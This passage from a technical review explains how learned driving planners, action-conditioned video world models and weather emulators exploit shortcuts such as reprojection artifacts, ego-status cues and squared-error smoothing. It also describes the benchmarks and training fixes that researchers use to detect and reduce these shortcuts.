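| Goes halfway toward the human's path | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Follows the human exactly | 1 | −1 | 100% |

Subtracting m removes any constant offset, so the second network scores 0 percent even though it drives off center. A low score therefore shows only that the recording driver's position does not influence the network, which can still drive badly.

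Networks that Bojarski and colleagues trained on human paths and tuned for distance between failures often scored above 50 percent. After the team replaced the human paths with hand-marked lane centers, the scores fell below 5 percent. The team calls the resulting road performance excellent but gives no figures for the same networks before and after the change.

The new targets work because human drivers wander from the center of the lane. Suppose the driver was 20 cm left of the center when the camera took a picture, and the software then shifts the picture 50 cm to the right. The car now appears 30 cm right of the center, so the correct path leads 30 cm to the left, but the distortion indicates a 50 cm shift. The drivers typically deviated by about 20 cm, so a network that relied on the distortion alone would usually miss by about that much, and it could do better only by using the road.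 The team weakened the cue further by choosing at random among cameras mounted at different places on the car, so the same apparent position in the lane came with different distortions.

### comma.ai's policies

Goff and colleagues found the same shortcut in their reprojective simulator, where the driving network used the artifacts to predict its next action. Their driving policy has two networks. The first turns each image into a set of numbers, called features, and learns to estimate things like lane lines, road edges and the car ahead. The second uses the features from the last two seconds to choose how to steer. They tried to block the shortcut by limiting how much information could reach the second network.

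Goff and colleagues added random noise to the features during training. A number with added Gaussian noise can carry at most ½·log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power, so the limit is one bit at S = 3. They set the total at roughly 700 bits per image so that the features would have little capacity left for fine artifacts after describing the road. The first network's weights also stay fixed while the second network trains, so the first network cannot adapt to pass on more of the distortion.

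They then compared three ways to train the second network. One used only recordings. The other two put the network in a simulator, where its own steering affected the images it received next. One simulator used reprojected images, and the other used images from a learned world model. In both, another network supplied the correct action. That network also received a later part of the recording, which showed where the human driver ended up, so it could find a path back from wherever the simulated car had strayed.

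The team ran the closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator with computer graphics. The car started with small offsets and had to settle into its lane or complete a lane change.

| | Recordings only | Reprojective simulator | World-model simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-center tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
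| Open-loop path error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

Of the three policies, the one with the lowest open-loop error drove worst, failing 19 of 24 lane-center tests. It had learned to match the human's path from places where a human had been, which is all the open-loop score measures.

MetaDrive renders its own images without reprojection artifacts, so the perfect lane-center result is good evidence that the second policy did not depend on them. It is weaker evidence that the information limit helped, because Goff and colleagues do not compare policies with and without it. Both simulator-trained policies also ran in real cars for about two months, with 500 users. The reprojective policy steered for 48 percent of the distance these users drove, and the world-model policy for 52 percent. A conventional system controlled the speed in both cases, and drivers chose when to switch the steering on,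 so the difference is weak evidence of which policy was better.

The learned world model avoids warping because it generates each frame from earlier frames, the car's commanded position and frames from later in the recording. But when Goff and colleagues commanded a smooth sideways movement of 0.5 m over 25 steps, the car in the generated video moved to the correct side but not as far as commanded, on average over 1,500 rollouts. Other world models also respond too weakly to actions. In this model, the later frames may have contributed to the weak response, since they show the car back on the human driver's path.

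### Predicting a car's path from its own motion

Driving networks can also learn shortcuts from real recordings. The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 recorded street scenes from Boston and Singapore and became the usual open-loop test for networks that plan a path from camera images. The main score is the average distance, in meters, between the planned positions over the next three seconds and the positions the car actually reached. Along with the images, many planners receive the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning, together called its "ego status".

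Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network, AD-MLP, that used no images. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras.

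AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m when its only input was the car's past positions. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49 m, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 m and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m. The last gain comes partly from leaked information about the future, because Zhai and colleagues followed the common practice of deriving the command from the car's recorded future motion. If the car moved more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds, the command was "left".

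VAD did slightly better on a second score, the share of planned paths that hit something, with 0.14 percent against 0.19 percent for AD-MLP. The difference was only two or three of 4,819 test samples. The measure was also too coarse for this comparison, because it counted collisions in about 2 percent of the paths that human drivers had taken safely. Zhai and colleagues present AD-MLP as a criticism of the test and call it an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

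Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, dropped the past positions as well, because a human driver had produced them. Their version still had an error of 0.35 m. They also tested the driving equivalent of the persistence baseline, a car that keeps its present speed and goes straight. Its error was 0.83 m, lower than that of UniAD (1.03 m) or VAD (1.25 m) without ego status. With ego status, UniAD's error fell to 0.46 m and VAD's to 0.37 m. Straight driving makes up 73.9 percent of nuScenes, and in most of it the car's present motion predicts the next three seconds very well.

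To find out what VAD used, Li and colleagues disturbed its inputs one at a time:

| Change to VAD's input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any object or map any lane, yet its planned path hardly changed by this measure. Its collision rate did rise, from 0.33 to 0.54 percent, so the images had some use. This result is still better evidence of a shortcut than the large errors from a false speed. Any planner needs the car's speed to predict where the car will be in three seconds, so a planner given a speed of zero could reasonably plan a short path.

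Li and colleagues added a score for how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. The network with only ego status planned such paths in 2.93 percent of cases, compared with 1.59 percent for UniAD with ego status and 8.62 percent for the car that always went straight. But this score could also be misleading, because VAD with its speed set to zero crossed the edge in only 1.23 percent of cases by planning paths that barely moved.

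AD-MLP's rule resembles the rule 0.9v, which ignores the motor of the cart with the braking driver. Both rules fit the recordings as long as the driver behaves as usual. Drivers on a street have many reasons to do something else, such as a child stepping off the curb, but few of these occur in a dataset of mostly straight driving.

Some designers have tried to stop the network from using the shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) separates reasoning about the scene from reasoning about the car's own motion, which makes it harder for the planner to rely on the motion. *CausalVAD* (2026) repeated the test with false speeds and reports that its training method makes the planner more robust to them.

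### What replaced distance from the human path

In published scores, a planner's distance from the human path predicts little about how well it drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this path error with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, whereas a useful error measure would come close to −1. With so few planners, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven but the second-worst driving score.

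AD-MLP finished none of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction and had a driving score of 18 out of 100. Bench2Drive tests models in closed loop, but it also has fewer straight roads than nuScenes. *iPad* (2025) lists an open-loop error of 3.64 m for AD-MLP on Bench2Drive, more than ten times its error on nuScenes. So recordings with fewer straight roads would have exposed the shortcut even without a simulator.

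*NAVSIM* (2024) tests driving planners on real recordings. It scores what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds while everyone else moved as recorded, rather than the path's distance from the human one. Hitting another road user or leaving the road normally gives zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, safety margins and comfort. The benchmark excludes every scene in which a car that kept its speed and direction scored above 80 out of 100, which reduced that car's overall score from 79 to 22. On the remaining scenes, a network with only ego status scored 65.6, planners with cameras about 84, and human drivers 94.8.

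NAVSIM is still an open-loop test, because the planner acts once and gets no feedback on the result. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive driving scores of eight planners had a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, a cautious planner that ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes slow driving.

The second version of NAVSIM adds a partial test of whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, generate views in advance from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver ended up after four seconds. The planner plans again from these views, and those nearest the end of its first path count most toward its score. Across 83 planners, this two-step score explained 80 percent of the variance in closed-loop scores, compared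 with 70 percent for a single-step score.

Generated views could bring back PilotNet's problem, so Cao and colleagues checked them with a planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on the real views and 61.0 on generated views from the same positions, but 44.2 on generated views from the shifted positions. Most of the drop in score therefore came from the new positions, not faults in the images. A planner trained on similar generated views could still learn to use their artifacts.

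On a leaderboard from March 2026, a network given only the car's own motion scored 14.1 on the harder scenes of this second version, and the best planner with cameras scored 54.5. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found that much of this gap disappears if the planner gets information about the place without seeing the traffic, so the gap is weaker evidence of a solution to the ego-status problem than it appears. They kept the ego status of a planner called DrivoR but replaced its camera images with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. These features can describe the road layout and how crowded the place usually is, but not which cars are there now or whether the light is red.

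| Test | Cameras | Earlier drives | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM (closed loop) | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine (closed loop) | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| Bench2Drive (closed loop, % of routes without infraction) | 30.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 |

The planner with memories stopped at some red lights it could not see. In most of these cases, the human driver had already begun to brake when the test started, so the planner could infer the stop from the car's deceleration, and the remembered crosswalk or junction made it sensible to keep braking. Each test lasted only four seconds. On Bench2Drive, the routes last much longer, and the car starts from a standstill, so its initial motion does not indicate what it should do next.

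These results show that a planner could ignore traffic and still get nearly the same NAVSIM score, not that the version with cameras does ignore it. Closed-loop testing alone doesn't solve this, since the gap on HUGSIM is also small. Löwens and colleagues point out that HUGSIM's scenes come from 12 mostly straight routes with little interaction. In RealEngine, inserting extra cars into the scenes widened the gap from 16 points to 26.

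A planner designed for closed-loop driving from the start can also pick up a cue from its own motion. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that had to wait behind an obstacle because oncoming traffic blocked the other lane. The researchers turned the waiting car in small steps and recorded the speed it planned. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming cars were still there. In the planner's training demonstrations, a car at that angle had probably already begun to overtake.

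## Video world models that ignore the commanded action

Action-conditioned video models for cars and robots often make too little use of the motion that a user commands, such as a path for the car or a series of arm movements. If a driving model responds weakly, the car in the video goes only part of the way to the commanded position, as in comma.ai's learned simulator. If a model ignores the command completely, the video shows whatever usually happened next in the training recordings.

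### Why a network can do well without the action

Write h for the past frames and a for the action. Under squared error, the best predictor that ignores a outputs the average of all frames that followed h in the recordings. The best predictor that uses a averages only over the frames that followed both h and a. Their losses differ by

loss(h) − loss(h, a) = E[Var(E[x(t+1) | h, a] | h)]

The right side is the variance of the expected next frame across the actions that occur after the same history, averaged over histories and pixels. It is zero if the history determines the action, as with the braking driver, and small if the actions vary but affect few pixels.

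Suppose a robot arm hangs between a cup and a box. It moves to the cup in 95 percent of the recordings and to the box in the rest. The two outcomes differ in 2 percent of the pixels, which are black in one and white in the other. A model that ignores the command can still get its mean squared error down to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in each of these pixels, or 0.00095 averaged over the frame, which is a PSNR of 30 dB. If the arm went each way equally often, the average error would be 0.005, about five times as much. Recordings of experts resemble the first case, because experts mostly take the sensible action, which is often apparent from the picture.

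Diffusion models can also ignore the action because their training input includes a noisy copy of the real future. When the noise is light, this copy already shows where the arm went. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) describe a related shortcut in driving models, which can remove light noise by averaging neighboring frames without learning the motion. They therefore drew noise levels from the noisier half of the range two thirds of the time during training, instead of half the time.

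*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "optimism bias" for a video model's tendency to show success even when the commanded action favors failure. It treats the probability of a generated video as proportional to the product of the video's likelihood given the first frame alone and a weaker factor that depends on the action. For example, if the first frame makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and a clumsy action favors failure by 4 to 1, the model still shows success in 19 of 23 samples.

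### Changing the action and nothing else

The direct test of whether a video model uses the commanded action is to run it twice from the same past frames, with different actions, and compare the two videos. With a diffusion model, both runs must also use the same random noise, because different noise gives different videos even for the same action. Any difference between the videos then comes from the action.

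*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) applies this test to a learned model of a robot's dynamics, which predicts states instead of frames. The paper replaces the true actions and measures the relative change in the forecast, which is zero for a model that ignores its actions. The substitutes include the previous action, the actions from another recording, and the average action in the training data. Using the previous action tests nothing if the robot repeats the same action, so the paper also checks that the true action changes from step to step.

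A large difference between the predictions for the original and substitute actions shows that the model uses the action, but its prediction for the substitute may still be wrong. Checking that prediction requires knowing what the substitute action would have done. A recording shows only the outcome of the action taken, so an experimenter can use a simulator to generate the outcomes of other actions.

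*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a video model's predictions with simulator output for 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. Its 1,750 test cases include expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions chosen by a learned controller, and random feasible actions. The simulator ran each action sequence from the same starting state that the video model received. A separate network then recovered the path of the robot's grippers from the simulator's video and the model's video. The network's position error on the simulator's videos was about 3 mm, which was accurate enough for the comparison.

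The main error score is the distance between the two paths, with a fixed penalty for videos in which the robot blurs, breaks or disappears. For six models trained on expert demonstrations, the error was 0.022 to 0.048 m higher on the other four kinds of action than on expert actions. Part of the increase came from the penalized videos, which became 3 to 7 percentage points more common. But the distance between the paths also grew in every model, by 0.010 to 0.035 m, so the models were producing wrong movements as well.

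In video worlds that a user explores with a keyboard, the commanded camera path can serve as the correct answer. The first picture rarely indicates which key the user will press, so a model can't score well by continuing the usual future. The choice of score still matters:

- Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, recover the camera's path from the generated video and rescale it to fit the commanded path before they measure the error. This is fair to models with different walking speeds, but it also forgives a model that always moves half as far as commanded. A separate test compares frames under several step sizes.
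- *WBench* (2026) resamples the path by distance traveled, so a pause along the way has little effect on the score.
- *WorldMark* (2026) criticizes single path errors for hiding drift, delay and stalling. It measures separately when the response begins, whether it stays on the commanded axis, and whether it lasts.
- *WorldRoamBench* (2026) scores the response to individual keystrokes as well as the fit of the whole path.

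### Actions that should fail

MiraBench tests for optimism bias by keeping the starting image the same but changing a successful robot action into one that should fail, for instance by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it. Video models that take written instructions receive a description of the same mistake. Vision-language models then label whether the video shows the failure. Their labels matched those of human annotators in more than 85 percent of held-out samples.

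| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same after further training on one robot | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same after further training on one robot | 92% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 (written instructions) | 58% | 87.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (written instructions) | 100% | 35.9% |

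The further training, mostly on successful demonstrations, made the smaller DreamDojo far better at ordinary tasks but worse at showing failures, as the product formula would predict. The larger model was no better than the smaller one at showing failures.

The failure scores are hard to interpret on their own. A model that rarely completes tasks will often show failure for the wrong reason, which may explain part of the smaller DreamDojo's 48.7 percent. The larger DreamDojo completed only 18 percent of ordinary tasks, yet the judges counted 87 percent of its failure cases as successes. They may have partly scored how closely each video resembled the model's ordinary one. If so, the 87 percent would still be evidence that the action had little effect, but not that the videos showed a completed task.

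### Training on more varied actions

If models ignore actions because they can predict them from the recordings, training on less predictable actions should help. Real roads are a poor place to record such actions, so Yang, Chitta and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. They trained their model, ReSim, on 4 million clips of web video, 85,000 clips of real driving with recorded paths, and 88,000 clips from CARLA. A competent program drove in some of the CARLA clips, while in others the software chose steering and speed at random, which caused the car to crash or leave the road.

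The test used 540 real clips from Waymo, a dataset the model was not trained on. The score measures how much the motion in the generated video differs from the path the car actually took, so lower is better. Vista is an earlier driving model.

| Model | No action given | Recorded action given |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |
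| Real video | 0.58 | 0.58 |

ReSim came closer to the real path without being given the action than Vista did with it. The past frames reveal much of what a careful driver will do next, so a test on recorded driving is weak evidence of whether a model follows unusual commands. No real footage exists for hazardous actions, so people compared videos from different models instead. They preferred ReSim's for both realism and following the path. In the examples shown, Vista failed to follow a command to steer off the road.

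Adding the CARLA clips improved the score from 1.18 to 0.86. The computer graphics can't have taught the model much about how real streets look, so the benefit probably came from the actions. However, the clips also doubled the number of examples with a precise recorded path, and ReSim hid the path in half of the real examples. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of more varied actions from the effect of more action data.

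Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training versions of the same robot model for 40,000 steps each, one on expert demonstrations alone and the others on mixtures that added the other four kinds of action one at a time. The path error fell with each addition, from 0.0314 to 0.0204 overall. Actions chosen by a learned controller brought the largest single improvement, but they were added last, and the order may have affected the size of that improvement. Expanding the data also reduced the error of all six existing models.

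### Giving more weight to what the action changes

Even in more varied data, most of the picture is background. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, try to correct this imbalance by reweighting the loss. At each training step, their method runs the model with and without the action on the same half-noised video. It weights each small patch by the size of the difference between the two outputs there, divided by the average size over all patches. To make the run without an action meaningful, they also remove the action from 10 percent of training examples and weight all patches in these equally.

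For example, a video of 1,000 patches might have 20 with an S of 10 and the rest with an S of 0.2. The average S is 0.396, so the weights are about 25 and 0.5, and the 20 patches carry half of the total weight instead of 2 percent. The total stays the same, so any benefit comes from how the method distributes the weight. Fang and colleagues show that this can restart stalled learning. Under equal weights, training stops when the gradients from the background patches exactly cancel those from the patches that depend on the action. Giving the action-dependent patches more weight breaks this balance.

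At the start of training, a network that ignores its actions gives nearly the same output in both runs, so the map S contains little information when the method is most needed. The half-noised video also contains traces of the real future, which can reduce the difference further. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these traces keep the comparison from being a true intervention. In their training curves, equal weighting often led at first and the new method overtook it later, which is consistent with the map becoming useful only once the model has begun to respond to actions.

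The average benchmark scores rose in all four tasks, for example from 57.66 to 61.79 on one set of simulated robot tasks and from 62.35 to 63.13 on RoboTwin, but these averages include many measures of appearance. In the camera task, scored with *iWorld-Bench* (2026), the average rose from 0.641 to 0.661, while one of the scores for following the commanded path fell from 0.621 to 0.547. The gain also depended on the settings. Fang and colleagues tried five other combinations of noise level and action removal. All five did worse than equal weighting on the camera task, and four did worse on RoboTwin. Background patches may well slow the learning of actions, but these results are weak evidence that reweighting makes a model follow commanded actions more closely.

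### Contrasting two futures with the same beginning

A pretrained video model may ignore an action even when the action is the only way to tell which future is correct. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* studies such a case in a video model with 4 billion parameters, already trained on robots and human hands. The researchers added a short code for the motion in a clip. The model reads a complete clip to produce the code, then has to regenerate the clip from its first frame and the code.

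The pretrained model could already generate a plausible future from the first frame, while the new connections for the code began with random weights. At first, the code therefore only disturbed the output, so training suppressed it. Once the output no longer depended on the code, the loss provided almost no signal for improving the code.

The remedy was to build the counterfactual test into training by pairing every clip with a retimed copy that has the same first frame. The copy may stay still, pause, change speed or run backward. Both versions share the same noise, so the code is the only input that can explain the difference between them.

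In the published example, a robot's left arm reaches for a tissue. After 2,000 training steps without pairs, the model sent the arm to a cup with both the code from this clip and the code from a motionless copy. With pairs, the motionless code produced a still video after 2,000 steps, but the moving code still sent the arm to the cup. After 13,000 steps, both videos were correct.

This is one clip, and the researchers do not show a model trained for 13,000 steps without pairs, so longer training alone might also have helped. The intermediate result makes sense because the copies mostly differ in when and how fast the arm moves, not in which object it reaches for. Training on them pushed the model to start using the code, but it took longer to learn the direction. The improvement required no new footage, so a lack of varied recordings was not the only cause of the problem.

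Chen and colleagues instead use pairs with different actions, which the simulator can run from the same starting state. Let A and B be the two resulting videos in the model's compressed form. They add a loss that trains the difference between the model's two outputs to match the difference between A and B. The input is pure noise and contains no information about either future. A model that ignores the action has an output difference of zero, so its added loss is the full |A − B|². Under the ordinary loss, it could output the average of A and B and incur only a quarter of that for each video. The background is the same in both videos, so it cancels out of the target.

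They also tried a second additional loss, which trains the model's internal features to predict how the grippers will move:

| Training | Path error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 0.0314 | 21.23 dB |
| Varied actions | 0.0204 | 20.66 dB |
| Varied actions and paired loss | 0.0176 | 21.05 dB |
| Varied actions and gripper loss | 0.0172 | 21.30 dB |
| Varied actions and both losses | 0.0138 | 22.33 dB |

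Varied actions gave the largest improvement, 35 percent, which supports the view that predictable actions were the main reason these models ignored commands. PSNR fell at the same time, so choosing between the first two models by PSNR would have favored the one that followed the commanded actions less closely. Together, the two added losses removed a third of the remaining error on the same data, so the ordinary loss had left information about the actions unused.

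A model's weak response to the commanded action can also be partly due to how its architecture feeds the action into the network. Chen and colleagues compared nine designs, all trained on the same varied data. The best design, which uses the action to rescale the signals inside every layer, had a path error of 0.0137. Seven of the others, including three that draw the commanded path onto the picture, had errors between 0.030 and 0.034.

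Contrastive training can also improve the action code itself. *OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cuts the moving part out of a clip and pastes it onto another background. It then trains an encoder to give both versions similar codes, and to give different codes to other moments from the original video. This discourages the encoder from encoding the scene instead of the motion, but the video model must still learn to use the code.

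### Bad actions that look safe

If a world model always shows what an expert would have done, every action a planner tests in it looks equally good. A model that only partly follows the commanded action can be just as dangerous. Suppose a car centered in its lane has 0.85 m of free space on each side, and a planner considers moving it 2 m to the left. A model that reproduces 40 percent of the movement shows the car 0.8 m from the center, still inside the lane. The planner would correctly rank this move as worse than a smaller one but would not detect that the car leaves the lane.

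Chen and colleagues found a clear case of a video model ignoring the commanded actions in a task where a robot has to empty a container. In the simulator, the controller's actions failed to lift the container. Given the same starting picture and actions, the video model showed the robot lifting the container and pouring out its contents. A controller trained on this video learns that the failed actions were correct.

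Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published method that improves a controller with experience generated by a video world model. On a task in which the robot turns an object with a QR code, the controller's success rate fell from 59 percent to 46 percent after one round and 14 percent after two. They attribute the decline to both wrong responses to actions and broken images, but the decline alone does not show which did more harm.

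In another comparison, the researchers filtered out generated videos that showed too little progress or whose motion did not match the commands. On the container task, their model, which followed commands more closely, then raised the controller's success rate from 52 to 65 percent, while a model trained on expert data raised it to 57 percent. In four tasks on real robots, controllers trained with their model succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often than those trained with the other model. With 25 trials per result, that is a difference of three to six successes, and the two models also differ in design.

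Yang, Chitta and colleagues used ReSim to choose between two driving planners in 300 real scenes where one planner failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video for each planned path, and a second network, trained on traffic violations in CARLA, scored the videos. Each planner alone scored about 47 out of 100 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, and always choosing the better path would have scored 94. Choosing with ReSim scored 74.1. When ReSim was trained without the CARLA clips, the score fell to 69.7, only slightly better than the 66.8 from averaging the two paths without any world model. Vista's own method of scoring actions reached 59.2, which was worse than averaging.

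## Weather emulators: smoothed forecasts and tests of their dynamics

A learned weather model receives the present state of the atmosphere and predicts a later one. It has no action input to vary, so researchers can instead disturb the starting state, or remove storms from the training data, and check the forecasts against known physics. Conventional weather models are a good reference because they solve the equations for air motion, heat and moisture on a grid, with approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid.

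The training data also depend on physics-based models. To start a forecast, meteorologists combine recent observations with a short earlier forecast to produce an analysis, an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A reanalysis repeats this for past decades with a single version of the physics-based model. Most learned models train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Researchers usually compare learned models with the IFS, ECMWF's own physics-based model.

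Much of the early testing used Pangu-Weather, which Huawei published in 2023. It has four networks, which step 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead on a grid of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator. It had slightly lower errors than the IFS on standard scores, and it takes very little computing to run. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, needed 16 core-hours for a set of Pangu-Weather forecasts, compared with 2,900 for a set from a physics-based model with a similar grid.

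### The double penalty

Suppose a storm lowers the air pressure by 20 hectopascals (hPa) in 100 grid cells. A forecast that shows the storm at full depth but entirely beside its true position is wrong by 20 hPa in 200 cells, the 100 that the storm covers and the 100 where the forecast put it. The squared errors add up to 80,000. A forecast with no storm is wrong only in the first 100 cells, for a total of 40,000, although the misplaced storm would be a more useful warning. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Pangu-Weather was trained with absolute error, which also counts the misplaced storm twice.

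The size of the effect depends on how predictable a weather system is. Take only the waves of one length from the true map and the forecast map, and scale them so that the true waves have a variance of 1. Let α be the standard deviation of the forecast waves and ρ their correlation with the true ones. The mean squared error is then

1 + α² − 2αρ = (1 − α)² + 2α(1 − ρ)

The error is smallest when the forecast waves' relative strength, α, equals their correlation with the true waves, ρ. If the correlation is 0.9, the best forecast has waves at 90 percent of their true strength. Once ρ falls below 0.5, a forecast with full-strength waves has a larger error than one with no waves. Small weather systems become unpredictable first, so a network that minimizes squared error should smooth them first and smooth larger ones at longer lead times. Video models blur frames for the same reason, since predicting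 the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes squared error.

### What a power spectrum shows

A smoothed weather map can look normal because the large highs and lows are still there. A power spectrum shows the missing small-scale detail by splitting the map into waves of different lengths and plotting the energy in each. Wavenumber n means n waves around the globe, each roughly 40,000/n km long. A smoothed forecast has realistic energy at low wavenumbers and too little at high ones. The shortest wavelength with realistic energy is the model's effective resolution.

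*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compared the spectra of Pangu-Weather, the IFS and ERA5. The IFS stayed close to ERA5 down to wavelengths of about 200 km at all lead times. Pangu-Weather already had too little energy at 500 to 700 km, many times its grid spacing, and the loss grew most during the first day. The effect on a small, intense storm could be large. In forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri made five and a half days ahead in July 2023, the central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, was 986 hPa in Pangu-Weather and 957 hPa in the IFS. The real typhoon reached 944 hPa.

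Uncertainty explains only part of this smoothing. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, whose average approximates the mean of the possible futures. Bonavita found that after 12 to 24 hours this average still had nearly all of ERA5's small-scale energy, while Pangu-Weather had lost much of it. After five days, Pangu-Weather had more energy in larger weather systems than the ensemble average did. Selz and Craig later listed limited network capacity and coarse internal representations as further causes of low effective resolution in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026).

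The loss function still strongly affects how much detail a network forecasts. In the formula above, (1 − α)² is the error from wrong wave strength, and 2α(1 − ρ) is the error from poor correlation, which a network can reduce by weakening its waves. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by separating the two parts in the loss. After further training with the new loss, the effective resolution of GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved.

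Smoothing also changes the relationship between variables. Away from the equator, the pressure force and the deflection from the Earth's rotation nearly cancel in large weather systems, so the wind blows almost along the lines of equal pressure. The part of the wind that exactly satisfies this balance is called the geostrophic wind. The remainder, the ageostrophic wind, is small but makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. Bonavita found that both parts weakened in Pangu-Weather's forecasts, especially the ageostrophic wind. Vertical motion over the sea, calculated from the forecast winds, was about 40 percent weaker than in physics-based forecasts at ERA5's resolution. These averages cover only a few days in September 2023, but they fit the double penalty well because the ageostrophic wind is harder to predict. A forecast can therefore have nearly correct pressure patterns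 but too little of the motion that produces rain.

### Disturbing a calm atmosphere

A network with weak vertical motion may still have learned how the atmosphere responds to a disturbance. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested this in Pangu-Weather with four experiments whose outcomes meteorologists know from theory and observation. They started from x̄, the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. Since the network N would change even this average state over time, they subtracted that drift at every step:

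x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄]

When x = x̄, the output is also x̄, so any further change comes from a disturbance the experimenters add. In all four experiments, the effects of a local disturbance spread outward from its source in a realistic way. The experimenters had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents this.

The hardest experiment left the wind and temperature unchanged but lowered one region of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which lies roughly halfway up the atmosphere by mass. Real weather outside the deep tropics rarely looks like this, because the wind has normally adjusted to the pressure. After one hour, air was flowing toward the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours the wind was stronger and had turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly along the height contours. Theory predicts this sequence and a time scale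 of several hours. The wind turned more slowly at the equator, where the Earth's rotation has little effect on horizontal winds.

In another experiment, weak low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hPa deep. Hakim and Masanam then removed all water vapor from a case that had intensified rapidly, and the storm decayed. This is correct, because condensing water vapor supplies a hurricane's energy. In the other two experiments, a steady heat source added in the tropics produced the expected wave pattern, reaching into both hemispheres, and a disturbance added to the winter jet stream over the Pacific produced a chain of cyclones with fronts.

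These results are strong evidence that Pangu-Weather does not merely replay whole weather maps from its training data. They are less precise evidence of how accurate the responses are, because Hakim and Masanam compared them with earlier research, mostly by their general form, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The starting disturbances for the cyclones and hurricanes also came from statistical patterns in ERA5, so those storms began in a form similar to the training data.

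### Do tiny errors grow as they should?

In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones. They grow first in thunderstorms and then spread to larger weather systems. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it implies that even nearly perfect observations could not extend forecasts indefinitely.

Selz and Craig (2023) tested Pangu-Weather by running groups of forecasts from slightly different starting states. They measured the variance of the wind within each group and compared it with that in ICON, a German physics-based model. When the starting differences were as large as present-day uncertainty, the two models broadly agreed. The variance in Pangu-Weather fell during the first day but then grew at a similar rate to ICON's, and after three days it was about half as large. The regions with the largest differences also matched reasonably well, with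 a correlation of 0.56.

When the starting differences were a thousand times smaller, the variance in Pangu-Weather grew only threefold in three days and ended up about five orders of magnitude below ICON's. If Pangu-Weather were right, forecasters could extend the range of their forecasts without limit by reducing the initial error.

In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned models of different designs. In a few, the differences grew quickly at first, so these models would have passed a test of growth rate alone. But unlike in ICON, the differences did not grow mainly where it was raining. In two of the models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth came from numerical noise on the graphics processors that normally run these models, and it disappeared on an ordinary processor (CPU).

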